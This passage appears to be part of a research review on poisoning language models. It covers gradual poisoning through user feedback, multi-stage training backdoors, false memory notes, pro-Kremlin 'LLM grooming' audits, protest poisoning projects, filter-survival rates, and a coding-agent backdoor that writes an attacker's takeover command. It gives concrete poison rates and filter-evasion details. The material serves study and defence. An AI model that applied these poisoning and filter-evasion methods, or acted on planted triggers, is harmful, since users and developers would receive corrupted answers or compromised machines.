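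The attacker can also change the model too little in each round for the developer to notice. Suppose a model gives a certain false answer 1% of the time, and each round of poisoned training raises the log-odds of that answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 0.1. After one round, the false answer appears 1.1% of the time. After 30 rounds, or just over six days on Cursor's schedule, it appears 17% of the time. This example assumes that the attack has the same effect in every round and that nothing counteracts it, so a real attack would probably progress more slowly.

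If the developer makes a new frozen copy of the model before each round of KTO or DPO, the copy limits only that round's change, and the total change can keep growing. The accepted region in Kloft and Laskov's network monitor moved with the data in much the same way.

Frequent updates can also make old honest data less useful as a defense against poisoning. Cursor trains on reactions to the current version of Composer or one very close to it, so last month's interactions affect the next version only through their effect on the current weights. An attacker therefore doesn't have to outweigh years of stored examples. Forgetting old data gave attackers the same advantage in Kloft and Laskov's calculations.

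But the attacker's own examples drop out just as quickly, and later clean training can erase what they taught. The German backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in Pythia slowly faded this way. If a company uses a model's answers as training examples, though, a planted habit could reinforce itself, as OpenAI suspects its models' habit of mentioning goblins did.

### Poisoning one training stage after another

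*BrainWash*, a 2024 paper by Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, studied an attack on image classifiers that learn one task after another. The attacker slightly altered the images for the newest task, and training on them made the classifier forget earlier tasks. The attacker needed the classifier's current weights and the newest task's data, but no data from earlier tasks. Chatbot users don't have this access. A developer who regularly retested old skills would also probably notice the loss.

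In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models in a way closer to how developers train chatbots. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught the models to refuse harmful requests. In some of these refusal examples, they added a trigger to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. They then preference-tuned the models with DPO or PPO, and in some runs poisoned that stage too by reversing people's choices on prompts with the trigger.

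Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (90 of them) was enough to raise the attack success rate above 90% straight after fine-tuning. Clean preference tuning then reduced it almost to zero. The table shows the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model when the researchers poisoned one or both stages and used DPO. The numbers of pairs are based on the assumption that they used the same 42,537 comparisons as Rando and Tramèr.

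| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% (180) | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% (about 640) | 92.8% |
| 0.5% (about 22) | 1% (about 425) | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (about 210) | 60.8% |

Splitting the poison between the two stages gave the best result. Sanderson and colleagues compare these attacks by adding the two percentages, although the percentages come from datasets of very different sizes. By that measure, the last row has the most poison of the three attacks that worked, but it has only about 300 poisoned examples, compared with nearly 450 in the row above. Its success rate may be lower because it has fewer poisoned examples, or because less of the poison came in the later stage.

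With PPO, poisoning only the fine-tuning stage or only the preference-tuning stage had almost no effect, even when the researchers reversed 5% of the preference pairs. Poisoning both worked on the larger models but not on the smallest. The researchers conclude that clean preference tuning had deactivated the backdoor from fine-tuning without removing it, so later poisoning could reactivate it. A developer who tested each stage for poison separately could miss the combined effect.

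Clean training seemed to have more effect in another of their tests. They poisoned a Llama model's fine-tuning data, ran a clean DPO stage, and then poisoned a final PPO stage, which did not restore the backdoor. When they poisoned the DPO stage instead of fine-tuning, the backdoor persisted into PPO.

The paper also considers separate attackers who don't know about each other. These attackers helped each other very little. When the two stages used different triggers, the fine-tuning trigger had only a small effect after poisoned DPO and no measurable effect after PPO. The strong results came when both stages used the same trigger, which a single attacker could do by returning for each update.

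These attackers could edit training examples directly, and the experiments covered two or three stages, not dozens of updates. Sanderson and colleagues also note that some reinforcement learning replaces human preferences with automatic checks, such as whether a calculation is correct. An outsider then has no preference labels to reverse.

### False notes in an assistant's memory

Many assistants remember users without retraining, by saving notes about them as text and adding the notes to later prompts. A malicious web page or document might get an assistant to save a false note, which could keep affecting its answers after the page is gone. People often call this memory poisoning, but the model's weights don't change. The note normally affects only one user, or a group if several agents share a memory.

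A false note in an assistant's memory is much easier to remove than the effects of poisoned training data. Google and Microsoft let users view or edit what their assistants remember, and once someone deletes a false note, the software can no longer add it to a prompt. But according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, when a user switches off training, their earlier chats remain part of any model that has already trained on them.

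Memory can still contribute to data poisoning. If a false note changes an assistant's answers and the company later trains on those conversations, the falsehood may enter the model's weights. A saved note could also act as a trigger. Williams and colleagues suggest that a user's ratings might teach a model to behave harmfully only when given a particular profile, which the memory feature could supply. Asking the same question from a new account is a simple way to check whether a strange answer comes from one user's saved notes.

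### Catching slow changes

A developer can detect gradual poisoning more easily by comparing each new version with a fixed older model, as Bursztein's advice about Gmail implied. Suppose the developer in the earlier example asks 1,000 questions on the affected subject after each round. The original model gives 10 false answers and the first update gives 11, a difference that could easily be chance. Even between the 29th and 30th rounds, the number rises by about 14, which is within the normal variation for a test of this size. But after about eight rounds the number reaches 22, an increase over the original model that is hard to attribute to chance.

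Comparisons with an older model are hard to interpret because developers want their models to change. After a few months of legitimate updates, a model will differ from the old one in thousands of ways, and someone has to decide which differences are suspicious. The developer could occasionally adopt a newer baseline after a thorough review. The comparison also works only if the test questions cover the subject the attacker targeted.

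Users whose ratings train the model should not also judge these tests. General safety tests may not help much. When 2% of users rewarded harmful advice in the Williams experiment, the model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. The researchers recommend that developers also inspect answers to the kinds of prompts the model saw in training. A second model could recognise openly harmful answers but often missed the subtler manipulation in the booking conversations.

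Releasing an update to a small group first limits the number of people a bad version can harm. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o and still missed the problem, so it promised to consider adding a testing phase for users who volunteer to give direct feedback. Long trials are hard to run when a new version comes out every five hours.

If these checks fail, the developer can go back to an earlier version. OpenAI realised on Sunday 27 April 2025 that the GPT-4o update had gone wrong, and changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It knew which version to restore because the trouble had started with a single update.

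Gradual poisoning has no obvious starting point. But if a developer has kept 144 versions and knows what false answer to look for, it can find where the problem began in about eight tests by testing the middle version, discarding the half that doesn't contain the start, and repeating. Restoring an earlier version would undo the genuine improvements made since then, and training again on the same stored data would bring the poison back.

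To remove poisoned data, a developer needs to know which accounts it came from, and privacy measures can make this harder. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. A company could still limit each account's contributions before removing the ID, or replace the ID with a random code that links all the data from one account without revealing the owner.

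Most tests of these defences against deliberate attackers used much simpler systems. Kloft and Laskov found in simulations that pausing updates when false alarms rose could limit an attacker's progress, and Ju and colleagues tested ways to screen out dishonest users. For deployed language models, the evidence comes from accidents. OpenAI's rollback worked after its test on users had failed to catch the problem, and Cursor's monitoring caught the fall in Composer's edits. Neither company describes testing its checks by training a private copy of its model on harmful feedback.

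## Campaigns to feed false content to AI systems, 2025 to 2026

Propagandists, advertisers and protesters have been publishing false or slanted text in the hope that AI systems will repeat it. Chatbots do repeat some of it, but it is hard to tell whether a model learned it in training or the chatbot found it on the web while answering. This is easier to tell in an experiment, because the researchers know exactly what they planted and where.

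### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites named after the Russian word for truth, has drawn the most attention of these campaigns. It launched in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites republish material in dozens of languages from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and carry no original reporting.

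Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that one of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard and the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network was aimed at AI systems rather than human readers. The nonprofit calls this "LLM grooming". As evidence of intent, NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow. Dougan told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network has spread Dougan's stories, but NewsGuard doesn't say that he runs it.

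The American Sunlight Project estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year, based on its average output over 48 hours. The estimate covers only what the network published, but NewsGuard wrote that all 3.6 million articles were now "incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) also described the articles as entering chatbots. The chatbots in NewsGuard's test cited only 92 different articles. Even if all 3.6 million had reached a collection as large as Olmo 3's after deduplication, they would have made up about 0.04% of its documents.

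NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three prompts for each claim. The first was a neutral question, the second assumed that the claim was true, and the third was an attempt to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for evading its safety rules. Of the 450 answers, 151 (33.55%) repeated the false claim, 217 refuted it and 82 did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles.

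### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate copies of each chatbot in each city. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the site to support the false claim.

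The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked why Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social, and six of the ten chatbots explained a ban that had never happened. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the false claim or were written to elicit it. NewsGuard gives no separate figures for the neutral prompts, so its report doesn't show how often the chatbots would have misled someone asking an honest question.

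NewsGuard also scored answers more strictly. It counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the claim with only a warning to be careful, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Alyukov's team acknowledges that about a third of the answers that cited Pravda without supporting it presented its stories as one side of "conflicting reports". A reader could easily take that to mean the stories might be true.

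The smaller study has a sampling problem too. Its 416 answers came from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times, so different questions could have changed the result considerably. Gemini alone gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. NewsGuard tested more chatbots, but it chose only claims the network was known to have spread.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, ran a third audit. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek questions in five languages about five broad topics related to the war, such as peace talks and refugees. The questions were split equally between neutral ones, biased ones, and demands for material to support a pro-Russian view.

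| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | Maristany de las Casas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 | 300 |
| Subject of the questions | 15 false claims spread by Pravda | 10 narrow claims and 3 well-known ones | 5 broad topics |
| Share of questions that were slanted | Two-thirds | None | Two-thirds |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 34% | 5% | Not measured |
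| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% | Under 1% |

The results of the first two audits differ much less on links to Pravda than on false answers. The third audit found only two such links, even though two-thirds of its questions were slanted, which suggests that people rarely see Pravda articles unless they ask about a particular Pravda story. They may still see other Russian propaganda, since 18% of answers in the third audit cited a source tied to the Russian state, including state broadcasters and sites linked to Russian intelligence agencies. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for those that demanded pro-Russian material.

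### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to data voids, subjects that few reliable pages cover. Their three questions about well-known stories, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, produced no links to Pravda in 96 answers. All 34 answers that linked to Pravda were about narrow claims, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Serious news outlets hadn't covered some of these claims, even to deny them, so a chatbot that searched for them found little except Pravda.

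The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links for all kinds of questions. This part of the argument is weak, because planted text should have the most influence where little other text contradicts it, whether a model gets it from training or from a search. Grooming would therefore also show up mainly on obscure subjects. Sadeghi, who also co-wrote the NewsGuard report, describes data voids in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) as gaps that propagandists exploit.

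Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, regardless of what Western media have covered, and that someone trying to exploit gaps in that coverage would be more selective. They may be right about the network's intentions, but a network that publishes millions of articles will become the main source on some subjects even if no one planned it.

If data voids are the problem, accurate articles on neglected subjects would help, as would a warning when a search finds few reliable pages. Blocking the Pravda sites is hard because the network keeps adding new domains and its stories also appear elsewhere. In the third audit, ChatGPT cited an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani website had reposted.

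### Search or training

None of the three audits can show whether a model learned a false claim in training or retrieved it. NewsGuard's report mixes the two, referring first to the data that chatbots retrieve and later to the saturation of training data. Maristany de las Casas says outsiders have too little data to judge whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

When a chatbot links to a page, it has probably just looked that page up. In one of NewsGuard's examples, a chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its report on 6 March. The chatbot almost certainly found the article through a search, because two weeks is far too short to collect an article, train a model on it and release the model.

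Answers without links are harder to interpret. At least 95 of the answers that repeated a false claim in NewsGuard's test had no link to a Pravda article. Gemini, which gave most of the false answers in the smaller study, never cited Pravda. Here the model may have learned the claim in training, found it on another site, or guessed. Guessing seems quite likely for Gemini, since its answers to the same question disagreed 17% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% for the other chatbots.

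A better test would be to ask the questions with search switched off and compare models trained before and after a story first appeared. If only the later models repeated an invented story, they would probably have learned it in training. Alyukov and colleagues instead used the chatbots' ordinary websites, because they wanted to know what users would see.

Results from live search can also change quickly. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported that in May the ten leading chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time. That figure includes answers that neither repeated nor refuted the claim. By the same measure, the March figure was 52%; the 33% figure counts only answers that repeated the claim. If the questions were comparable, the failure rate more than halved in about two months. Developers can block a site from search results much faster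 than they can train a new model, although they may have changed the models as well.

The network's stories could still reach training data indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, an investigation with the research company CheckFirst, found links to Pravda sites there. A link in a footnote adds almost nothing to the training text, but a model could learn a false claim from the sentence the link supports. The investigation didn't test whether this had happened to any model.

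In early 2026, a technology journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that falsely claimed the journalist was a champion hot-dog eater. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app and other chatbots were repeating the claim. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* presented this as an example of training-data poisoning, but no company could have retrained its model so fast. The subject was also a data void, since nobody else had written about hot-dog eating among technology journalists.

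Advertisers use the same weakness. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that peptide sellers had spammed a Reddit forum for "biohackers" to influence what AI systems told people. Researchers at Cornell tested a similar method without posting anything. They altered Reddit comments before the comments reached an AI search system. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that adding one promotional sentence to a comment could get a restaurant recommended. These campaigns target live search, but developers also train models on Reddit content.

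### State media in Chinese training data

The best evidence that mass-produced political text affects commercial models comes from research on Chinese state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, began with the training data. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for long passages from these articles.

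About 3.1 million documents matched (1.64% of the total), 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so other sites had probably copied much of the text.

The researchers also tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had memorised state media. They gave each model the first ten words of 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases and checked whether it supplied the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which was at least as high as their rate for phrases typical of Chinese web text in general. A model that can finish a long phrase word for word has probably seen it in training, so these completions are stronger evidence that state media was in the training data than answers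 to questions about the news.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, extra pretraining on scripted articles, followed by ordinary post-training in English. After 6,400 articles, when asked questions about China in Chinese, it gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media about similar events had a smaller effect, which suggests that the scripts themselves mattered, not just the subject or the language. But Llama 2 had previously been trained on relatively little Chinese text, so there was little to offset the new articles.

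They also asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers, translated into a single language, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the split was about even.

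The researchers then looked at 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured the government compared with their answers in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern for the newer GPT-5.5.

The differences between languages could have other causes. Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China even without government direction, and a model would learn from that. Censorship also removes criticism that might have balanced the state's version. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single part of their work is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results as a whole.

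The Chinese government was trying to influence readers, and the researchers believe that any effect on AI models has so far been unintentional, so this isn't data poisoning in the strict sense. But it shows what repetition on a huge scale can probably do. The Pravda network publishes about as many items a year as there are matching Chinese documents, but they are spread over dozens of languages, and in most of those languages a free press contradicts them.

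Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a large amount of text with consistent wording, in a language that has little training data and is mostly confined to one country. The Pravda network publishes in some small languages, including Irish, but Alyukov and colleagues asked their questions in English, and Maristany de las Casas used English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. If the network has influenced any model's training, tests in these five languages are among the least likely to detect it.

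### Poisoning as protest

Some people openly say they want to damage AI models. Futurism reported in January 2026 on a new project called Poison Fountain, which tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect harmful training data. Its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity. According to an anonymous source, its members work for major US AI companies.

The Reddit group r/poisonai also started that January and had 46,000 followers by August. Its members post absurd stories as if they were news. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* says the aim is to show how readily AI models present falsehoods as fact. Reddit told the trade magazine AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts were clearly satire (*Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, 2026).

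The group's best-known success came in June 2026, when an AI feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer and said someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature.

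This was another case of false search results, and the hoax didn't need to change the models behind the feature. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, the feature scans the web and writes answers from the pages it cites. The company uses models from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral (Dellinger, 2026, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*).

Artists began poisoning images earlier, to discourage companies from training on their work without permission. GZERO Media's *Warning* describes Nightshade, a program that alters a picture so that it misleads an AI model that trains on it. Its developers at the University of Chicago reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could make an image generator draw the wrong thing for a particular word. The researchers put those pictures into the training data themselves, so the result doesn't show that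 artists' uploads have changed a commercial image generator.

Supporters see these methods as a legitimate response to companies that ignore people's wishes. T.J. Thomson, a media researcher, suggested treating data poisoning as a response to a violation of artists' and users' moral rights. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI is data poisoning a new form* (2026) compares it to civil disobedience and workplace sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that AI systems are often easy to manipulate, but finds it hard to see poisoning them as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-made text online.

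The main objection is that poisoning can hurt people outside the dispute. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage". A false medical claim could harm a patient who trusts a chatbot, or someone who reads the original post and doesn't realise it is a joke. The Cornell researchers kept their altered comments off Reddit for this reason, calling it "ethically unacceptable" to pollute public information. The objection applies less to Nightshade, because the altered picture looks much the same to people and affects only models that train on it. Even so, those models' users may suffer more than the company that took the picture.

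Neither Poison Fountain nor r/poisonai has publicly shown that it changed a trained model. Their broad aim of making models less reliable is also probably the hardest for an outsider to achieve, because general damage, unlike a simple backdoor, seems to depend on the poison's share of the training data. If each of the Reddit group's 46,000 followers wrote ten posts of 200 tokens, and every post reached a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the posts would make up less than 0.001% of it.

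A group that announces its purpose is also easy to exclude, because developers who know about r/poisonai can drop the whole forum from their training data. The rabies story would be harder to remove completely, because it had already spread to a site that looked like a local news outlet.

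## What survives filtering and later training, 2024 to 2026

Planted text scattered over thousands of ordinary pages is harder to remove than an openly hostile forum, because developers have to rely on general-purpose filters to catch it. If it gets past them, its effect must still survive post-training, which changes how the model answers. Researchers have measured both steps, mostly in separate experiments.

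### From a comment box to a training set

Graf and colleagues estimated that a comment aimed at a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in training data. Most of the losses came in filtering, which only 5.5% of the pages carrying planted comments survived. That figure combines three filters:

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055.

Simple rules let through 28.8% of the pages. They reject blocked addresses, pages or words of unusual length, and text with too many symbols or too much repetition. Of the remaining pages, 40.4% passed a language filter, which requires at least two common English words and a classifier confidence above 65% that the page is in English. A quality classifier then scored each page that was left, and 47.1% scored above the cut-off for their topic.

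None of these filters checks whether a comment is true. One test comment claimed that gravity doesn't exist in Australia, and its page easily passed the quality filter. But the filters evaluate each page as a whole, so attackers can't improve their odds much by revising a comment. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, and the survival rate didn't rise significantly.

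Targeting only English pages might help more, raising the chance to about 0.3%, because most pages that failed the language filter were probably just in other languages. However, many sites require an account. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% had a form that accepted comments without one. If an attacker could use only those forms, and pages with those forms passed filtering at the same rate as the rest, the chance for a random page would fall to about 0.03%. The attacker would then have to try about 800,000 pages to place 250 comments, the number of documents that was enough for Souly's gibberish backdoor.

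Advertisements fail as a route for poisoned text even with a more capable crawler. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty. They then loaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs each page's scripts, so the advertisements would appear. About three-quarters of the slots held advertisements in separate frames, whose text isn't part of the page. The readable text in another 5.6% was all automatic link suggestions from Google or stray code. They excluded sponsored articles, which are part of the page and should reach a crawler like any other text.

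The 0.13% estimate comes from a simulation on stored pages, so no moderator or spam filter could intervene. Most of the pages with comments run on WordPress. A test installation of WordPress with default settings accepted automated comments without a login, but site owners can add protection. The study tested only the open filters used for Olmo 3's data. Commercial developers' filters are private and may be stricter or more lenient.

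### Faulty code and rewritten pages

The pages in that study were mostly genuine text with a small false addition. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested material that is meant to be wrong throughout. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, the protest project that serves crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. In a sample they checked by hand, 66.5% of the code documents had faults such as broken logic or misused functions. Yet 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed the filters designed for StarCoder2, an open code model, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The filters check whether code is properly formed, and code with these faults usually meets that standard.

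The same researchers tested tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of machine-generated pages. A trivial punctuation change raised the share of tarpit pages that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from Poison Fountain and two tarpits. An older tarpit page had also entered FineWeb, an open pretraining dataset. Only 14 of the 564 documents came from Poison Fountain, and all of them came from sites run by the tools' developers. 564 documents are far too few to damage a large model's general performance, and they don't all repeat the same message, which a model might otherwise learn.

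Some developers also have another model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase poisoned pages, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia. Planted gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents, because the rewriting model treats it as noise. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase is supposed to keep a text's meaning, including any false claims.

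Rewriting may therefore protect against backdoors better than against belief poisoning. An artificial trigger survived in only 6.7% of documents, but the harmful answers planted with it survived in 70%. A trigger made of ordinary words would probably survive more often, since paraphrasing is less likely to remove them.

### How much post-training removes

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison language models during pretraining and test whether the effects lasted through post-training. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then put them through clean fine-tuning and DPO. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect:

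- A trigger made some models write gibberish in response to every test prompt.
- Another trigger made models reveal the text of their prompts, which might contain private information.
- Planted preferences and false facts, such as California being larger than Texas, changed the models' answers without any trigger.

The fourth attack tried to make models obey harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. After post-training, these models were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. The safety training included many harmful requests paired with safe answers, so it opposed this backdoor much more directly than it did the other attacks. The researchers also suggest their models may not have been capable enough to learn the behaviour. The gibberish backdoor was the easiest to plant and survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens, about a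 million, were poisoned.

Graf and colleagues found that a planted preference between companies mostly disappeared after fine-tuning. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, poisoned models favoured the promoted company in comparisons than clean models of the same size did. The token counts assume 40 training tokens per parameter, as in the study.

| Parameters | Poison rate by tokens | Poisoned tokens | Increase before fine-tuning | Increase after fine-tuning |
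|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the effect followed the number of poisoned tokens more closely than their share of the training data. The larger model at 0.01% was trained on twice as many poisoned tokens as the smaller one at 0.1%, and the two preferences were almost equally strong. The three sizes in between fit the same pattern. This is some evidence that the absolute amount of poison matters for beliefs as well as backdoors, although larger models may simply learn more from each example. Beyond a few million poisoned tokens, adding more made little difference.

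Fine-tuning then removed more of the effect from the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its increase, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The 2.3 points left in the largest model at the lowest rate could be due to chance, because there were so few test questions. The poison in each run was just 40 short texts repeated many times, so more varied texts might have had a more lasting effect.

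### A backdoor that fine-tuning brought out

Hu and colleagues got nearly the opposite result when they planted a backdoor in coding agents by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. The backdoor made an agent write a command that would give the attacker control of the user's machine. The researchers then post-trained the agents with fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, all on clean data.

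The table covers the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, at each of these stages. It gives the average share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded.

| Trigger | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a file path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare characters | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

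The backdoor became much more effective after fine-tuning because the pretrained model hadn't learned to follow instructions in a chat. Clean examples then taught it to answer requests with commands, which allowed it to act on the rule it had learned from the poisoned data.

A single attempt succeeded only 50.9% of the time with the file path and 1.8% with the rare characters.

The poison's effectiveness depended heavily on how the researchers wrote it. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant gave the harmful command, while others described the rule in ordinary prose, like technical documentation. With the file-path trigger, the prose worked on 92.7% of prompts and the conversations on 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way, but doesn't correct what the model has learned about which command a situation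 calls for. The prose documents are also harder to filter because they lack a telltale chat format.

Ordinary tests would have missed the backdoor. On similar tasks without the rare characters, the poisoned models produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

But an outsider would struggle to plant this much poison. The 0.1% rate meant roughly 500,000 documents, which the researchers added after the data had been filtered. At the odds Graf and colleagues found for comments, an outsider would have to try nearly 400 million pages to get that many into a dataset.

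### Why the two results differ

Larger models lost more of the planted preference but acted on the backdoor more often. This may be because clean chat examples rarely contain the backdoor's trigger, whereas training on ordinary answers could affect how a model compares companies. But the trigger can't be the whole explanation, because in the 2024 study by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, planted preferences survived post-training without a trigger, while the backdoor for harmful requests failed despite having one.

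The amount of poison doesn't explain the difference either. At the lowest rates, the largest models in both studies received about half a million poisoned tokens, and little of either effect remained at the end. The preference had fallen to 2.3 points, and the backdoor worked in only 0.07% of single attempts. The results diverge at the 0.1% rate, where the preference model received 52 million poisoned tokens and the agent 100 million. A twofold difference seems too small to explain why one effect nearly vanished and the other reached 92.7%, especially since ten times as much poison barely changed the preference.

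The difference in post-training is a more convincing explanation. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models on general chat and safety examples. Hu and colleagues used a mixture in which nearly half the examples taught command-line work, the skill the backdoor relied on. Clean training may therefore strengthen a planted behaviour if it teaches a closely related skill.

The trend with model size is also less certain than it looks. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so the smallest received about seven times as many tokens per parameter as the largest. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* found that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training, which could account for part of the trend. When Hu and colleagues gave larger models more text in a few extra runs, the poison's success didn't rise steadily with model size. A fair comparison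 would plant both kinds of poison in the same pretraining run and use the same post-training, which neither study did.

### Poison that never mentions its target

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, taught models to connect a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appeared in the training data. A developer who suspected poisoning and searched the data for either one would not find it. The researchers wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, but warned that attackers could use the same method.

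The method resembles the concealed poison that Wallace and colleagues designed in 2020. The researchers searched for poisoned texts whose gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as the secret's, by maximising

match = cosine of the angle between gradient(secret) and gradient(poison).

If the match is close to 1, training on the poison changes the model much as training on the secret itself would.

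Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough for the secret to be detected. The researchers tested for it by checking whether the right tokens were among the model's 20 most likely choices. A model that had never seen the poison would rank a given one of these random tokens in its top 20 about 0.04% of the time (20 out of 49,136). For their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the chance of getting such a strong result by luck was about 1 in 10⁵⁵. This is very strong evidence that the model had trained on the poison, but a token can be in the top 20 and still hardly ever appear in an answer.

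The poison didn't contain the secret, but it was easy to filter out because it read like a jumble of words. An off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality. The attacker also needs to know the victim's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and must train a similar model to design the poison. A black-box attacker might manage this with an open model, but would have to guess for a private one. The experiments stopped before post-training.

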